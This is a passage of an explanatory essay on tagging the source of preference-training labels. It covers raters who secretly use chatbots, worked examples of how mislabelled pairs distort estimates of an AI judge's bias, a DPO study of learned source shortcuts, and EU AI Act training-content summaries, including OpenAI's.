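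These are shares of researchers, not of answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier figures for workers. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. All of this evidence concerns writing, and no published study appears to measure how often raters delegate the choice between two responses to a model. The rate could be lower, since clicking takes less effort than writing, or higher, since a click is harder to trace.

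Most of the clues that researchers rely on come from the text itself. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model use, 64% cited a style that resembled AI writing, and 64% cited unusually fast completion. A ranking has no writing style, so only the second of these clues applies, and a fast rater may just be careless. Of the same 44, 57% removed the suspect answers, 27% kept them with a flag, and 14% kept them with no special treatment, so some machine-written answers stay in the data labeled as human.

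Agreement rates are little help in finding labels that raters secretly produced with a model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labelling tasks of 14 papers and found that language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A rater who secretly uses a model could therefore pass for an unusually good one, and a quality check based on agreement would favor that rater.

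Using a language model doesn't always make an annotator's labels worse, as the Skywork annotators showed when they worked with one under a strict protocol. A developer who permits this help can record it, but if annotators hide it, their comparisons will be wrongly tagged as human-only.

### When 30% of the human pairs are machine-labelled

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs tagged "human" and 20,000 tagged "machine", but raters took 300 of the human labels from a chatbot that shares the judge's bias. As in the earlier example, 70% of people prefer the short answer and the judge picks it 10% of the time.

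| Quantity | All 1,000 labels human | 300 from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Machine share of the signal at a weight of 0.2 | 80% | 86% |
| Machine share of the signal at a weight of 0.05 | 50% | 65% |
| Short answer wins in "human" pairs | 70% | 52% |
| Judge's apparent bias | 60 points | 42 points |
| Estimate after subtracting that bias | 70% | 52% |

The false tags distort the measurement of bias more than the balance of weights. The developer can offset the higher machine share with a lower weight. But the "human" pairs are now biased too, so subtracting the difference between them and the judge's labels leaves 30% of the judge's bias. Testing on held-out pairs from the same raters would make the result look correct, because those pairs have the same bias.

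In the averaging model, with a machine bias of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error from 1,000 genuine human pairs is 0.0010. If 300 of the labels come from the chatbot, it rises to 0.0019. A developer who could identify those 300 and discard them would have an error of 0.0014, so 700 pairs with reliable tags give a better estimate than 1,000 without. Collecting more pairs from the same raters can't bring the error below 0.0009. The chatbot labels also make the judge look less biased than it is, so the best machine weight appears to be about 0.01, twice the value that genuine human pairs would give.

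To check for this, a developer can have people relabel a random sample under supervision, without access to a chatbot. With 200 such labels, the gap between 70% and 52% would be about five standard errors. But if the judge's bias were only 5 points, the false tags would shift the human rate by 1.5 points, too little to detect with 200 labels.

### Showing tags to the model

The training program needs the tags, but the model's input doesn't have to include them. The one good reason to include them is that if every prompt says who ranked the pair, a flexible model can learn two sets of preferences instead of an average. In the example, it could learn that the short answer wins 70% of the time when a person ranks the pair and 10% when the judge does. The developer would then use the human note whenever the model answers real users. This follows from the averaging formula, not from an experiment,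 and the model would learn what people prefer from the human pairs alone.

A note about the pair is the same for both responses, so it doesn't reveal which one won. A note attached to a single response is riskier because it can reveal the winner. Human corrections win by definition, so a model given the note "edited by a person" beside one response can pick the winner from the note alone.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested how readily a model learns such a shortcut, with retailers as the sources. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 pairs, in which the preferred response always chose the product that better met a shopper's request. Each product carried the name of one of two invented shops, and the target shop had the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. They then gave the models a choice between two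 equally good products, one from each shop. Another test compared Amazon, as the target, with eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

| How often the target had the better product in training | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | About 50% | 54–63% |
| 50% | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% | 25–29% | 18–25% |

Preference training can thus teach a model to keep favouring a source when the source is no longer related to quality, even if every training label was correct. The models chose the target roughly as often as it had won in training. Balanced training also removed their existing preference for Amazon. Song and colleagues did not train the models further on other data, so the experiment doesn't show how long a learned preference lasts. It also tested shops, not raters, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the name refers to.

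Telling a model to ignore the source may not work. In a separate test on products with no stated price, five models chose the item from a retailer they favoured 69% to 96% of the time. Telling them that the source had nothing to do with price changed those rates by at most 1.3 percentage points. Keeping tags on individual responses out of the text is safer. Even then, a model may recognise human or machine writing by its style, as judges seem to recognise their own writing.

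### What datasets and standards record

Published preference datasets vary widely in what information they keep. The version of the TL;DR summary data that Nath and colleagues used includes the human raters' confidence, while UltraFeedback includes model scores.

Papers that describe a dataset tend to describe its annotators as a group. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) checks whether papers from 2018 to 2025 report the annotators' expertise, language proficiency and country of residence, and how the researchers screened crowdworkers. These details help a reader judge a dataset, but a training program can't use them to identify who produced each label.

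PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard from 2013, provides a general way to keep finer records. It describes things, the activities that produced them and the agents responsible. In the bread example, the pair is a thing, each ranking is an activity, and the judge and annotator 212 are agents. PROV can also link a relabelled pair to its earlier version, which would prevent the confusion between them. It doesn't specify which facts to keep, so a developer could follow the standard and still omit the judge's instructions.

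### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment, and has separate sections for machine and human labels.

- Section 2.5 asks whether the provider created synthetic data to train the model on another AI model's outputs, and gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. The provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used for this, and give information about other models.
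- Section 2.6 asks for a description of other data, including datasets that the provider paid people to label.

The template does not require the number of preference pairs, the share that people ranked or the weight of each source. According to the notice, providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data, only which of three very broad ranges its total size falls in.

Public datasets such as UltraFeedback belong in a different section, even if a model labelled them. Providers have to name a dataset there only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text, that they used. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so a company that trains a model from scratch on trillions of words could leave it out. It is also slightly unclear whether Section 2.5 covers AI judges. The section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and a provider might argue that ranking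 human-written answers is enrichment, although the mention of AI feedback suggests otherwise.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) follows the same sections. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data and mentions specialised internal and third-party models without naming them. For human data, it refers to work by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals. It doesn't state whether people or models ranked the preference pairs.

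A more complete form would not settle that either. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored five early summaries against 242 criteria. Three earned full marks for transparency on synthetic and other data, but the criteria follow the template, which has no question about who ranked what. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues more broadly that the EU's rules and a similar Californian law leave the practices and reasoning behind datasets hidden. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions both human trainers and synthetic data, in equally general terms.

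The EU duty is now enforceable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must use the template, and since 2 August 2026 they have risked fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but lacked it.

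A developer who tags every pair with its source can complete sections 2.5 and 2.6 by counting records. Nobody can recover the tags from a published summary, so anyone who plans to reuse a dataset needs the tagged records.
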